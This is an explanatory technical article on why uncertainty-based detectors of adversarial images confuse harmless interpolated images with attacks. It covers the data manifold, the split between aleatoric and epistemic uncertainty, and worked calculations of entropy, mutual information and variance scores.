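# Why uncertainty measures confuse interpolated images with adversarial examples

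## Detecting adversarial examples by measuring uncertainty

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, usually by a change too small for a person to notice. One way to detect such inputs is to measure how uncertain the model is about each input and flag those with high uncertainty. However, harmless but unusual images, such as a double exposure made by averaging two photographs, can also make a model uncertain, and some uncertainty measures give them scores similar to those of adversarial examples. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) drew attention to this problem in image classifiers, and most of the evidence still comes from them.

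### Classifiers and their confident mistakes

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three for a colour picture). A neural network multiplies and adds these numbers through a series of layers, using weights learned in training, and produces one raw score per class. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. A classifier for handwritten digits might give 0.97 to "7", 0.02 to "1" and almost nothing to the other eight digits. People read these numbers as class probabilities, and the largest as the model's confidence.

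A high softmax probability is not reliable evidence that the network is certain. Training pushes the network towards high probabilities for the right labels on the training images, but doesn't check its outputs on other images. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) illustrate how the softmax can turn a large raw score far from the training data into a probability near 1, although no training image supports it.

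Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for a very small change to the pixels that would produce a label they chose. With barely visible changes, they made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of different pictures "ostrich". Random noise did far less damage. Digits so noisy that people could hardly read them were still classified correctly about half the time, so the damage depends more on the direction of the change than on its size.

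Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found an attack that needs much less computation. The attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts each pixel in that direction by the same small amount. One digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Researchers have proposed many defences since then, yet *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that the weakness is still typical of convolutional networks, the standard architecture for images.

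This is a security problem because the classifier makes these errors with high confidence. If a classifier is wrong but reports high uncertainty, the system around it can fall back on something else. Gal and Ghahramani give the example of a post office that sorts letters by zip code and passes the doubtful ones to a person. A confident error triggers no such check. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, describe a case with no attacker. In May 2016, the perception software of an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, and the crash caused the first death involving such a system. They suggest that high uncertainty on that prediction might have averted the crash. An attacker tries to cause the same kind of error deliberately and can choose when.

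### From attack to uncertainty, and back again

The argument for using uncertainty to detect adversarial examples depends on where images lie in the space of possible pixel values. A greyscale digit of 28 by 28 pixels consists of 784 numbers, and almost every way of setting those numbers gives meaningless static. Realistic digits seem to occupy only a thin, curved region of that space, which researchers call the data manifold. Slanting a 3 slightly or thickening its stroke moves the image along the manifold, while adding specks moves it away.

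Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, based a detector on this idea. They reason that moving along the manifold can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, but people still see the original object in an adversarial image, so the adversarial change must push the image off the manifold. This intuition has some support, and Feinman and colleagues present it as an assumption.

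The network had no training examples off the manifold, and many different settings of its weights would have fitted the training images about equally well. Those settings can give conflicting answers on an image that lies off the manifold. Measuring this conflict would give an indirect measure of distance from the manifold, and hence a warning of attack. Smith and Gal explain that an indirect measure is attractive because pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to how alike two pictures look, and directly estimating the probability of a whole image is very difficult with so many pixels. A threshold on uncertainty also needs no examples of attacks. Feinman and colleagues contrast this with detectors that learn from known attacks and may miss new ones.

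According to this argument, attacks move images off the manifold, where models are uncertain. A detector has to make the reverse inference, from high uncertainty to an attack. That inference is sound only if hardly anything else makes the model uncertain, which the argument doesn't establish. Influenza causes fever, but a doctor who diagnosed influenza from fever alone would be wrong about many patients. Similarly, scanner noise, odd camera angles, unfamiliar objects and blended images could all make a model uncertain without an attack.

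Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) still use this reasoning in *USAD*, which compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. They expect adversarial images to lie off the clean manifold, which changes how widely the network's internal features spread, and to respond less stably to a little added random noise. They acknowledge that the test detects any difference between the two sets, so a harmless shift in the incoming images may also trigger it. The test has a proven cap on its false alarm rate, set at 5% in their experiments, but the cap applies only to clean batches from the same source as the reference set, so it doesn't cover a batch of harmless but unusual images.

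### Two reasons for being uncertain

A model can be uncertain about an image for two quite different reasons, and the detection argument involves only one of them.

If someone writes a digit so carelessly that it could be a 1 or a 7, even the best possible classifier would divide its probability between the two. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more training images of the same sort do not remove it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating uncertainty estimates, describes it as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true probability of every label given the image. Aleatoric uncertainty also depends on what information the classifier receives. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that an extra measurement can separate classes that otherwise overlap. For example,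 the neighbouring digits of a zip code might show whether the writer meant a 7.

Suppose the same classifier receives a photograph of a shoe. Nothing in its training data resembled a shoe, so equally good digit classifiers might give quite different answers. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data. Attacks should produce this kind of uncertainty, according to the manifold argument, and Kendall and Gal stress that a model of aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data. A detector whose score mixes the two kinds will also respond to the careless 7, an unaltered image that may lie on the manifold.

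Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes, but the data must be relevant. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which no amount of additional data from the usual source reduces the uncertainty, while a single observation from elsewhere eliminates it. Similarly, a million more handwritten digits would teach the classifier nothing about shoes. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the distinct quantities researchers have used them for. They list Smith and Gal among the many who blur the line between a model's predictions and the process that generates the data. The distinction is still useful for the shoe and the careless 7, but it becomes risky when someone treats a computed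 score as one kind of uncertainty or the other rather than as an estimate.

### Getting several opinions from networks

An ordinary network returns the same probabilities each time it processes a given image, so repeated runs produce no disagreement to measure. The Bayesian approach compares predictions from every plausible setting of the network's weights, counting each setting in proportion to how plausible it is given the training data. Nobody can do this exactly for large networks, so most work on detection uses one of two approximations.

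Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network does not fit the training data too closely. It is normally turned off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, pass the same image through the network many times with different units switched off each time, and compare the outputs. They prove that this approximates Bayesian averaging. The method works on any network trained with dropout, and the only extra computation is the repeated passes. To illustrate it, they rotated a handwritten 1 step by step. At the intermediate angles the network labelled the image a 5, but the outputs varied so widely between passes that the label could not be trusted.

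A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same images. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) use five by default in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Each network starts from different random weights and is trained on the images in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' class probabilities. The networks should agree on familiar images and should tend to disagree on images unlike the training data. Training the ensemble takes several times as much computation as training one network.

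Neither method guarantees disagreement where it should occur. Five networks that share an architecture and a training set may all make the same mistake on a strange image. Young proves, for two idealised ways of training, that the spread of an ensemble depends on the training procedure and does not track epistemic uncertainty. In one, the spread shrinks to zero while epistemic uncertainty remains, and in the other, the spread is left over from the random starting weights and its size depends on the engineer's settings.

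### Thresholds, false positives and AUC

Researchers turn an uncertainty score into a detector by picking a threshold and flagging every input that scores above it. A harmless input that gets flagged is a false positive. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false positives. To compare detectors without committing to one threshold, researchers try all of them and plot the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless inputs flagged. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC.

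The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. For example, if two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless images score 0.6 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of an attack and a harmless image, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector does worse than chance, because attacks tend to get lower uncertainty scores than harmless inputs. This can easily happen, since an attack works by raising the probability of a wrong class or lowering that of the right one. Flagging the inputs with the lowest uncertainty instead would beat chance on that particular test, but it would also flag the ordinary images that the model classifies with the most confidence.

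An AUC also depends on which harmless inputs the tester includes in the negative class, the set a detector should let through. Feinman and colleagues included normal images and images with added random noise of about the same size as the adversarial changes, but no blended images. The noisy images were a sensible precaution, since without them a detector could score well by reacting to any disturbance.

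### What the early tests left out

By 2018 several groups had used dropout to detect attacks, but with different measures of uncertainty. Smith and Gal mention one detector that averaged the entropy of the sampled predictions (how evenly each prediction spreads its probability over the classes) and another that used mutual information, which reflects how far the predictions disagree. They also mention a detector by Feinman and colleagues that used the variance of the predictions. Smith and Gal remarked that research had mostly overlooked the effect of the choice of measure.

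To bring out the differences between uncertainty measures, Smith and Gal tried interpolations, images made by moving part of the way from one picture to another. These images aren't designed to fool a classifier, and a person can usually see that they lie between two classes. Some measures still treated them like adversarial inputs, so a detector built on those measures would raise false alarms. Smith and Gal noted that earlier work with such measures had not assessed inputs of this kind. In a footnote, they guessed that nobody using predictive entropy, the entropy of the averaged prediction, had run into the problem because the test cases had been too limited. Their own detection test, on photographs of cats and dogs, also left out interpolations and used ordinary and noisy pictures as its negative class.

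## Where interpolated images and adversarial examples lie relative to the training data

Smith and Gal interpolated images in two ways. One usually produces images off the data manifold, and the other is meant to produce images on it. Whether an uncertainty measure can separate harmless interpolated images from adversarial examples depends partly on which kind of interpolation is used and on whether adversarial examples actually lie off the manifold.

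### Two ways to blend images

Pixel interpolation takes a weighted average of two images, pixel by pixel. If x1 and x2 are the images and a is a number between 0 and 1, the blend is

x = a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2

With a = 0.5, a pixel with brightness 0.8 in one image and 0.2 in the other gets brightness 0.5. A halfway blend of a 3 and a 7 shows both digits in grey, one on top of the other. Nobody writes digits like this, so the blend usually lies off the manifold even though both originals lie on it.

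Latent interpolation needs an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from that code. To blend two images, one encodes them as z1 and z2, averages the codes and decodes the result:

x = decode(a·z1 + (1 − a)·z2)

The decoder has learned to draw digits, so the result usually looks like a single digit with an intermediate shape. The image halfway between a 1 and a 7, for example, might be an upright stroke with a very short bar at the top, which a person could easily have written.

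A simplified example shows why the two methods differ. Each image consists of only two numbers, and all realistic images lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Averaging the coordinates of the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), which is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.707 from the origin, or about 0.293 inside the circle. The images can also be described by their angles, 0° and 90°, which play the part of latent codes. The average angle is 45°, and the point at that angle, about (0.707, 0.707), lies exactly on the circle.

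The more two images differ, the farther their pixel blend lies from the manifold. For two images on the unit circle separated by an angle θ, the midpoint lies 1 − cos(θ/2) inside the circle. This distance is only 0.004 for images 10° apart, but it is 1 for images on opposite sides, whose midpoint is the centre. Similarly, a blend of two nearly identical 7s may still look like a normal 7, but a blend of two very different digits doesn't resemble anything in the training data.

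Suppose an attacker moves the image (1, 0) inward by 0.293, to (0.707, 0), where the classifier gives the wrong answer. This adversarial example is as far from the circle as the harmless blend at (0.5, 0.5). Even a detector that measured distance from the manifold perfectly would give both the same score, so distance alone isn't enough to identify an attack. A point in the plane can leave the circle only inward or outward, but a real image can leave the manifold in hundreds or thousands of directions. Two inputs at the same distance may lie in different directions, so a detector that also used direction might do better.

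### Four kinds of input that are easy to confuse

Researchers use words like "ambiguous" and "out-of-distribution" loosely for images that are difficult for a classifier. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines ambiguity precisely. An input x is truly ambiguous if P(c | x), the true probability that x belongs to class c, is above zero for more than one class. This is a property of the data and doesn't depend on the classifier. In simple tasks such as reading digits, an image is truly ambiguous if a person who knew the task perfectly would accept more than one label for it. The definition is broad, since it includes an image that is a 7 with probability 0.99 and a 1 with probability 0.01.

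Ambiguity is one of four properties that a detector's users could easily mix up:

| Property | Meaning | Depends on the classifier? | Example for a digit classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | More than one label has a probability above zero | No | A stroke that could be a 1 or a 7 |
| Off-manifold | The image lies outside the region of realistic images | No | A clear 3 with specks all over it |
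| Invalid | No label applies | No | A picture of a shoe |
| Near the decision boundary | The classifier's preferred class would change after a small step | Yes | A clear 4 that a badly trained network narrowly prefers to call a 9 |

An input can have several of these properties at once. A double exposure of a 3 and a 7 is off-manifold, and it is also ambiguous if people accept both labels or invalid if they reject both. A picture of a shoe is invalid for a digit classifier, but it is realistic as a picture, so it is off-manifold only if "realistic" means "realistic as a digit". An adversarial 3 still looks like a 3, so it is neither ambiguous nor invalid. It may also be far from the decision boundary if the attacker has pushed it deep into the region that the classifier labels "8".

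Weiss and colleagues ran a classifier on the 10,000 test images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and inspected by hand the 300 on which it spread its probability most evenly over the classes. They found only 18 that might be truly ambiguous. Some of the other 282 were invalid, and others were ordinary digits that the classifier was still uncertain about. A network's uncertainty is therefore a poor way to find ambiguous images, and MNIST has too few of them to test a detector.

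### Making digits that lie between two classes

Researchers who want ambiguous images in large numbers have to generate them, mostly by latent interpolation. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) built a dataset called Ambiguous-MNIST by mixing the latent codes of pairs of MNIST digits and decoding the mixtures. They gave each image several labels, drawn at random according to the class probabilities of an ensemble of digit classifiers. The decoder also produced junk, so they filtered out images on which an ensemble disagreed strongly (high mutual information). They then balanced the selection so that each class covered a wide range of entropies. The dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

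The filter makes these images less suitable for testing uncertainty measures. It discards images with high mutual information, so a later finding that mutual information is low on ambiguous digits would follow partly from how the digits were chosen. Mukhoti and colleagues discarded the classifiers they had used for filtering and trained new ones for their experiments. This reduces the problem, but networks trained on similar digits may well disagree about the same images. Weiss and colleagues object to the dataset on these grounds and designed their own generator, AmbiGuess, to work without an uncertainty measure.

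In an autoencoder trained on all ten digits, the straight line from the codes for 0 to the codes for 7 may run through the codes for 4. The image halfway along would then be a clear 4. In AmbiGuess, Weiss and colleagues avoid this by training 20 separate autoencoders for each pair of classes, so that no third class can lie between the two.

They also shape the space of codes to keep the two classes well apart. During training, a third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the encoder's codes from points drawn at random from two chosen clusters, one per class. The encoder learns to produce codes that the discriminator can't distinguish from those points. If the clusters are centred on (−3, 0) and (3, 0), the codes for real digits gather around those centres and leave a gap around (0, 0). Decoding a point in the gap gives a digit that combines features of both classes.

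The discriminator also supplies the labels by estimating how well a code fits each of the two classes. These estimates are scaled to add up to 1, which makes them a pair of probabilities. AmbiGuess keeps a test image only if the two probabilities differ by at most 0.25, so the most uneven label allowed is 0.625 to 0.375. For variety, AmbiGuess samples more often from parts of the gap where a small change in the code makes a large change in the picture.

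Weiss and colleagues compared the two datasets by testing classifiers on their images. If an image is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, even an ideal classifier's top choice will match the recorded label only about half the time, but the label should almost always be one of its top two choices. A good ambiguous dataset should therefore produce a top-1 accuracy near 50% and a top-2 accuracy near 100%. The table gives averages over four network designs, trained either on ordinary digits alone or on ordinary digits plus ambiguous ones from the same dataset.

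| Training images | Measure | AmbiGuess | Ambiguous-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and ambiguous | Top-1 accuracy | 53% | 72% |
| Ordinary and ambiguous | Top-2 accuracy | 98% | 91% |
| Ordinary only | Top-1 accuracy | 42% | 65% |
| Ordinary only | Top-2 accuracy | 64% | 85% |

When the training data includes ambiguous digits, AmbiGuess comes much closer to the ideal on both measures than Ambiguous-MNIST does. One reason is that 37% of the images in Ambiguous-MNIST have unambiguous labels, so a classifier can get them right with its first choice.

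AmbiGuess does less well in the last row of the table, where classifiers trained only on ordinary digits had the right label among their top two choices for just 64% of its images. If these images were simply mixtures of two familiar digits, both digits should be near the top of the list. Weiss and colleagues had expected lower accuracy, because the generated digits are out-of-distribution as well as ambiguous for a classifier that hasn't trained on similar images. A detector that flags them could be responding to either property. Adding such images to the training data removes most of this confusion.

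### When a decoder leaves the manifold

The argument that latent interpolations lie on the manifold depends on how well the decoder captures it. Smith and Gal explicitly assume that their autoencoder does this reasonably well, but they also identified places where it doesn't. By searching the latent space, they found a code that decodes to a meaningless shape, which their classifier still labelled a 2 with high confidence.

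A decoder will turn any code into some image, even a code far from those of all the training images. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) illustrates this with an autoencoder that compresses each image of a digit into two numbers. Points in its latent space decode to realistic digits, in-between shapes or garbage. Averaging the codes of two real digits is less likely to produce garbage than choosing a code at random, but the garbage that Mukhoti and colleagues had to filter out came from such averages.

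Better training can't keep every interpolated image on the manifold if realistic images of the two classes form separate regions. A decoder is a continuous function, so the decoded picture changes gradually as the code moves from one image to another, and some of the pictures along the way must fall between the regions. Handwritten 1s and 7s shade into each other, so a path between them can stay among realistic digits, but a path from a shoe to a handbag has to pass through unrealistic images.

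This limit applies to AmbiGuess on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, shoes and bags. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that realistic ambiguity is impossible between most of its classes. They looked through 300 of the generated pictures, and most showed two items overlaid, with their features merged only where the shapes allowed it. These latent interpolations look much like the double exposures that pixel interpolation produces. The generated digits were better, with only a few clear failures among 300. One was an obvious 0 with a barely visible line inside it, which AmbiGuess had labelled as possibly a 1.

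### Do attacks leave the manifold?

Feinman and colleagues assumed that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, explain why this might be so. A classifier's decision boundaries run through the whole space of possible images, including regions with no training data. An image may therefore be far from any boundary along the manifold but very close to one in a direction that leaves it. In the circle example, training fixes where the boundary between two classes crosses the circle, but not where it runs inside. The boundary could pass just inside the circle near a point that is a long way round from the other class, and a slight push inward would then change the classifier's answer.

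Malinin and Gales also describe attacks that stay on the manifold. These "natural adversarial attacks" are realistic images very close to the original that the classifier puts in a different class. In some cases the classifier is wrong. In others the image really does belong to the different class, such as a 7 whose bar is slightly longer than that of a similar 1. They expect all of these images to lie near the boundaries between classes, and argue that no classifier can avoid them entirely because some error is inevitable where classes overlap.

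This account is geometrically plausible, but testing it requires data whose manifold is known exactly. Gal and Smith discuss such an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, who replaced images with points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a space of many dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million random points to tell which sphere a point came from, then searched for errors while keeping every altered point exactly on its sphere. They found adversarial examples this way, so an attack doesn't have to leave the manifold. These examples were also just as typical as any training point, because the data were spread uniformly over the spheres.

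Gal and Smith reply that the network should have been built to classify a point the same way however it is rotated on its sphere. Rotation never changes the label, so such a network would need only one training point from each sphere to classify all the others correctly. They prove more generally that a model has no adversarial examples if label-preserving changes never affect its output and its uncertainty rises fast enough away from the training data. However, they do not claim that such a model exists, and nobody knows all the changes to a photograph that preserve its label. The proof is therefore little help in locating the errors of an ordinary network.

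Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, object to the spheres for a different reason. People can't see points in a high-dimensional space, so it makes no sense to ask whether a change to one is imperceptible. The two spheres also never touch, whereas real classes often do, as with 1s and 7s. The spheres experiment refutes the claim that every adversarial example is off-manifold, but it's weak evidence of how common on-manifold attacks are among images.

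Gal and Smith's experiment with images supports the off-manifold account. They made a dataset from the digits 0, 1 and 4 by defining a probability density over two-number latent codes and decoding 5,000 samples from it, so they knew the true density for each image. When they attacked a classifier with the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, the density fell on average as the images became adversarial, and it was already low while the images still resembled the originals. However, this is a rather easy test for the account to pass. The manifold has two dimensions in a space of 784, so almost any change to the pixels, including harmless noise, would move an image off it.

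### A test with a known manifold

Kindermans and Staats designed a more demanding test, with images that people can judge and a manifold with many more dimensions. Each image shows a curve on a 60-by-60-pixel grid, and the task is to determine whether the curve crosses itself. A list of 1,200 numbers determines the curve's shape, so changing those numbers moves the image along the manifold. A program works out the correct label after every change, because a change can create or remove a crossing and so change the correct answer.

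A standard image network trained on about 66 million images of curves, each used only once, classified 98.75% of new curves correctly. Pixel changes that were very hard to see reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. Attacks along the manifold were tried at nine sizes, and the most effective reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. Larger changes along the manifold did not lower accuracy further, since they often altered the true label and could also make the curve easier to classify.

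The attacks also differed in which curves they succeeded on. Kindermans and Staats estimated each curve's distance from the true boundary, meaning the smallest change along the manifold that would alter its correct label. Pixel attacks succeeded on almost any curve, including obvious loops far from the boundary. Attacks along the manifold succeeded mostly on curves closer to the boundary than usual, which people also found hard to classify. One would expect to find ambiguous images and good latent interpolations in roughly the same places.

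As a further check, they retrained the network on curves with random noise added to the pixels, which in effect thickens the manifold until it contains the attacked images. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, which is strong evidence that these attacks had worked by moving images to places where the network had no training data.

Nobody can say exactly which changes take a photograph off the manifold, because different lenses and compression methods all leave marks on the picture. Noise training has helped much less on photographs than on the curves. Kindermans and Staats note that several defences used a trained image generator as a stand-in for the manifold and that attackers got past them. They think the idea is sound and blame the failures on the difficulty of learning a good enough manifold. A detector faces the same difficulty, since it too must work with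 an imperfect estimate.

### Evidence from photographs

By contrast, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* that if a change is too small to alter what an image shows, the image still belongs to the distribution it came from. To test this, they attacked classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes, changing each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range. They then ran nine out-of-distribution detectors on the attacked images, with thresholds that flagged 5% of clean photographs. The detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of the attacked images for CIFAR-10, and between 0.06% and 8% for CIFAR-100.

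These rates are close to those for clean images, which Chen and colleagues count as evidence that the attacked images are in-distribution. But a low detection rate doesn't establish where the images lie. The 0.06% rate, for example, came from a detector that flags images on which the classifier has low confidence. It flagged far fewer attacked images than clean ones, apparently because the attack had made the classifier more confident. The result does show that ordinary detectors seldom pick up whatever distance such attacks put between an image and the manifold. The changes were also very small, and larger ones might be easier to detect.

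In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) compared the natural images of a class with all the images that a network confidently assigns to it. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, but the natural images of one class vary along only about 10 or 20 dimensions, depending on the counting method. To find other images that the network assigns to the class, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the network gave the class a probability above 0.9. The resulting images still looked like noise to a person, and they spread over about 3,060 dimensions by one counting method and at least 500 by the other.

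This mismatch would make it easy for an attack to leave the manifold. On a 20-dimensional surface in a 3,072-dimensional space, a small step in a random direction has on average less than 1% of its squared length along the surface. And because the images that a network accepts as a cat fill so much of the space, a short step from a picture of a dog is likely to reach some of them. Salvatore and colleagues tested part of this reasoning on 18 networks and found that those that were harder to attack confidently accepted a narrower range of images. Even in the best of these networks, the accepted images had about 250 dimensions per class, far more than natural images do. The study does not measure how far successful attacks end up from natural images, but it explains why there is so much room for them.

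*GeoDetect* (2026) looks for the departure in the embeddings of models that match images with text, such as CLIP. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents an image inside the model. The paper assumes that the embeddings of clean images lie near a manifold and derives the embedding that an optimal attack would produce. In a direction where clean embeddings have variance s, the attack multiplies the original component by λ/(s + λ), where λ is a positive constant. With λ = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps a tenth of its component, while one with variance 0.01 keeps 99%. The attack thus suppresses the directions in which clean embeddings vary most, so those in which they vary least come to dominate. In measurements on photographs, attacked embeddings did have more of their energy in the directions of least variation. This is good evidence of a departure in embedding space, but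 the departure may be much smaller in pixel space, because a barely visible change to the pixels can grow as it passes through the network.

Other attacks target the space between classes. *NatADiff* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to create whole images that a classifier gets wrong, and steers them towards the region where two classes meet. For 12 pairs of classes, it plots the classifier's internal features for these images and for real photographs. The generated images form clusters between the true class and the attacker's target class. Plots that flatten many dimensions can distort distances, and the method deliberately steers images towards this region. Still, these images fool a classifier while lying roughly where one would expect a good interpolation to lie.

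### Where the two groups overlap

The evidence favours the view that the most common attacks, which make small changes to pixels, produce images that lie off the data manifold, but this does not hold for all attacks. Some interpolated images also lie off the manifold while others do not, and each kind resembles the images that certain attacks produce.

Pixel blends and pixel attacks both usually leave the manifold, and they can do so by similar amounts. On CIFAR-10, researchers most often limit an attack to a change of 8/255 per colour value, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A blend of 97% of one photograph and 3% of another changes no value in the first by more than 0.03, so it fits within the same limit. The second photograph determines the direction of the blend's change, whereas an attacker chooses the direction that most worsens the classifier's answer.

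Latent blends of similar classes resemble on-manifold attacks because both lie near the true boundary between classes. The blends are much less like a pixel attack on a clear 3, which may be off the manifold and far from any true boundary. A detector that accurately measured distance from the manifold would separate that attack from a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. However, it would still falsely flag a double exposure and miss an on-manifold attack.

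## How entropy, mutual information and variance score each kind of input

An uncertainty-based detector scores an image using the class probabilities that several sampled models give for it. The usual scores are predictive entropy, expected entropy, mutual information and softmax variance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) describes the first three as parts of the most widely used method for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and cites Smith and Gal for that method.

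### Computing the scores

Suppose there are T sampled models and C classes. The models may be T passes through one network with dropout switched on, or the T members of a deep ensemble. Model t gives class c the probability p_t(c), and Σ means adding up over all models or all classes. The computation takes five steps:

1. Average the models' predictions: p̄(c) = (1/T) Σ_t p_t(c).
2. Compute the entropy of that average, which is the predictive entropy: H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄(c) ln p̄(c).
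3. Compute the entropy of each model's own prediction and average the results, which gives the expected entropy: E = (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t).
4. Subtract to get the mutual information: I = H(p̄) − E.
5. For the softmax variance, compute the variance of each class probability across the models and average over the classes: V = (1/C) Σ_c (1/T) Σ_t (p_t(c) − p̄(c))².

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm, ln. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of ln C when all C classes are equally likely. For two classes the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. This equals one bit, the unit used in the many papers that take base-2 logarithms.

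Predictive entropy and expected entropy differ only in whether the averaging comes before or after the entropy. If all the models give the same prediction, the order makes no difference and the mutual information is 0. If they disagree, the average is more even than the separate predictions tend to be, so its entropy is higher. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give an equivalent formula that shows the disagreement directly:

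I = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_c p_t(c) ln( p_t(c) / p̄(c) )

For each model, the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted distribution is from the average. It is 0 if the two are equal and positive otherwise.

The name "mutual information" comes from another interpretation. Gal and Smith explain it as the information we would expect to gain about the network's weights by learning the image's label. If half the models are sure that a picture shows a cat and the other half are sure that it shows a dog, we learn from the label which half to trust. But if every model gives the two labels equal probability, learning the label gives us no reason to prefer one model over another.

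An ordinary network runs once per image (T = 1), so its mutual information and variance are 0 for every image, and only entropy can be used as a score.

### A worked example with two classes

The table below shows predictions from a classifier that labels digits as 1 or 7. Each pair of numbers gives the probability of "1" and then of "7". The predictions are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and real models behave less neatly on real interpolations. Both attacks start from a clear 1 and are designed to make the classifier predict "7".

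| Input | Models' predictions | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Softmax variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | All (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent interpolation, ambiguous | All (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Pixel interpolation | Half (0.99, 0.01), half (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.240 |
| Attack that fools half the models | Half (0.99, 0.01), half (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.240 |
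| Attack that fools all the models | All (0.01, 0.99) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

For the pixel interpolation, the average probability of each class is (0.99 + 0.01)/2 = 0.5, so the predictive entropy is ln 2 = 0.693. Each model on its own is nearly certain, with an entropy of −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.056, so the expected entropy is also 0.056. The mutual information is the difference between the two, 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637. Every probability is 0.49 away from the average of 0.5, so the variance of each class is 0.49² = 0.240.

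The models disagree on the pixel interpolation because they never trained on overlaid images, and on the half-successful attack because the altered pixels move the image across some models' decision boundaries but not others'. The two lists of predictions are still identical.

The attack that fools every model leads to the same predictions as the clean image, but with the classes swapped. Entropy depends on how evenly the probability is spread, not on which class gets most of it, so a wrong answer has the same entropy as an equally confident right one.

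### Inputs that no threshold can separate

All four scores are computed only from the output probabilities. If two images produce the same probabilities, they get the same score, and any threshold flags both or neither. Combining the scores or training a second classifier on the outputs doesn't help, because the numbers are still the same for both images. Distance-based measures avoid this limit because they use the network's internal features, which can differ even when the outputs match.

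In the example, a detector that flags predictive entropy above 0.5 catches the half-successful attack but also flags both interpolations. With mutual information and the same threshold, the ambiguous digit passes and the pixel interpolation is the only false positive. Mutual information therefore avoids false positives caused by ambiguity, but it still doesn't distinguish a harmless off-manifold image from an attack.

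Expected entropy does worst here. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags only the ambiguous digit, which is unmodified, and misses both attacks. It can still detect attacks that make the individual models less confident, but it doesn't measure disagreement between confident models, which the manifold argument predicts for off-manifold images.

No score in the table flags the complete attack, which fools every model, without also flagging the clean image. Entropy and mutual information together sort the five inputs into three groups, but the clean image is still grouped with the complete attack, and the pixel interpolation with the partial attack.

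Real images rarely produce exactly the same probabilities, so detection depends in practice on how much the scores of attacks and harmless inputs overlap. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared several Bayesian neural networks on clean images, attacked images and images with random Gaussian noise. The networks were uncertain about the attacked images and behaved similarly on the noisy ones. Rawat and colleagues concluded that such networks could be considered for detecting attacks, but the similarity also suggests that such a detector would have trouble telling attacked images from noisy ones.

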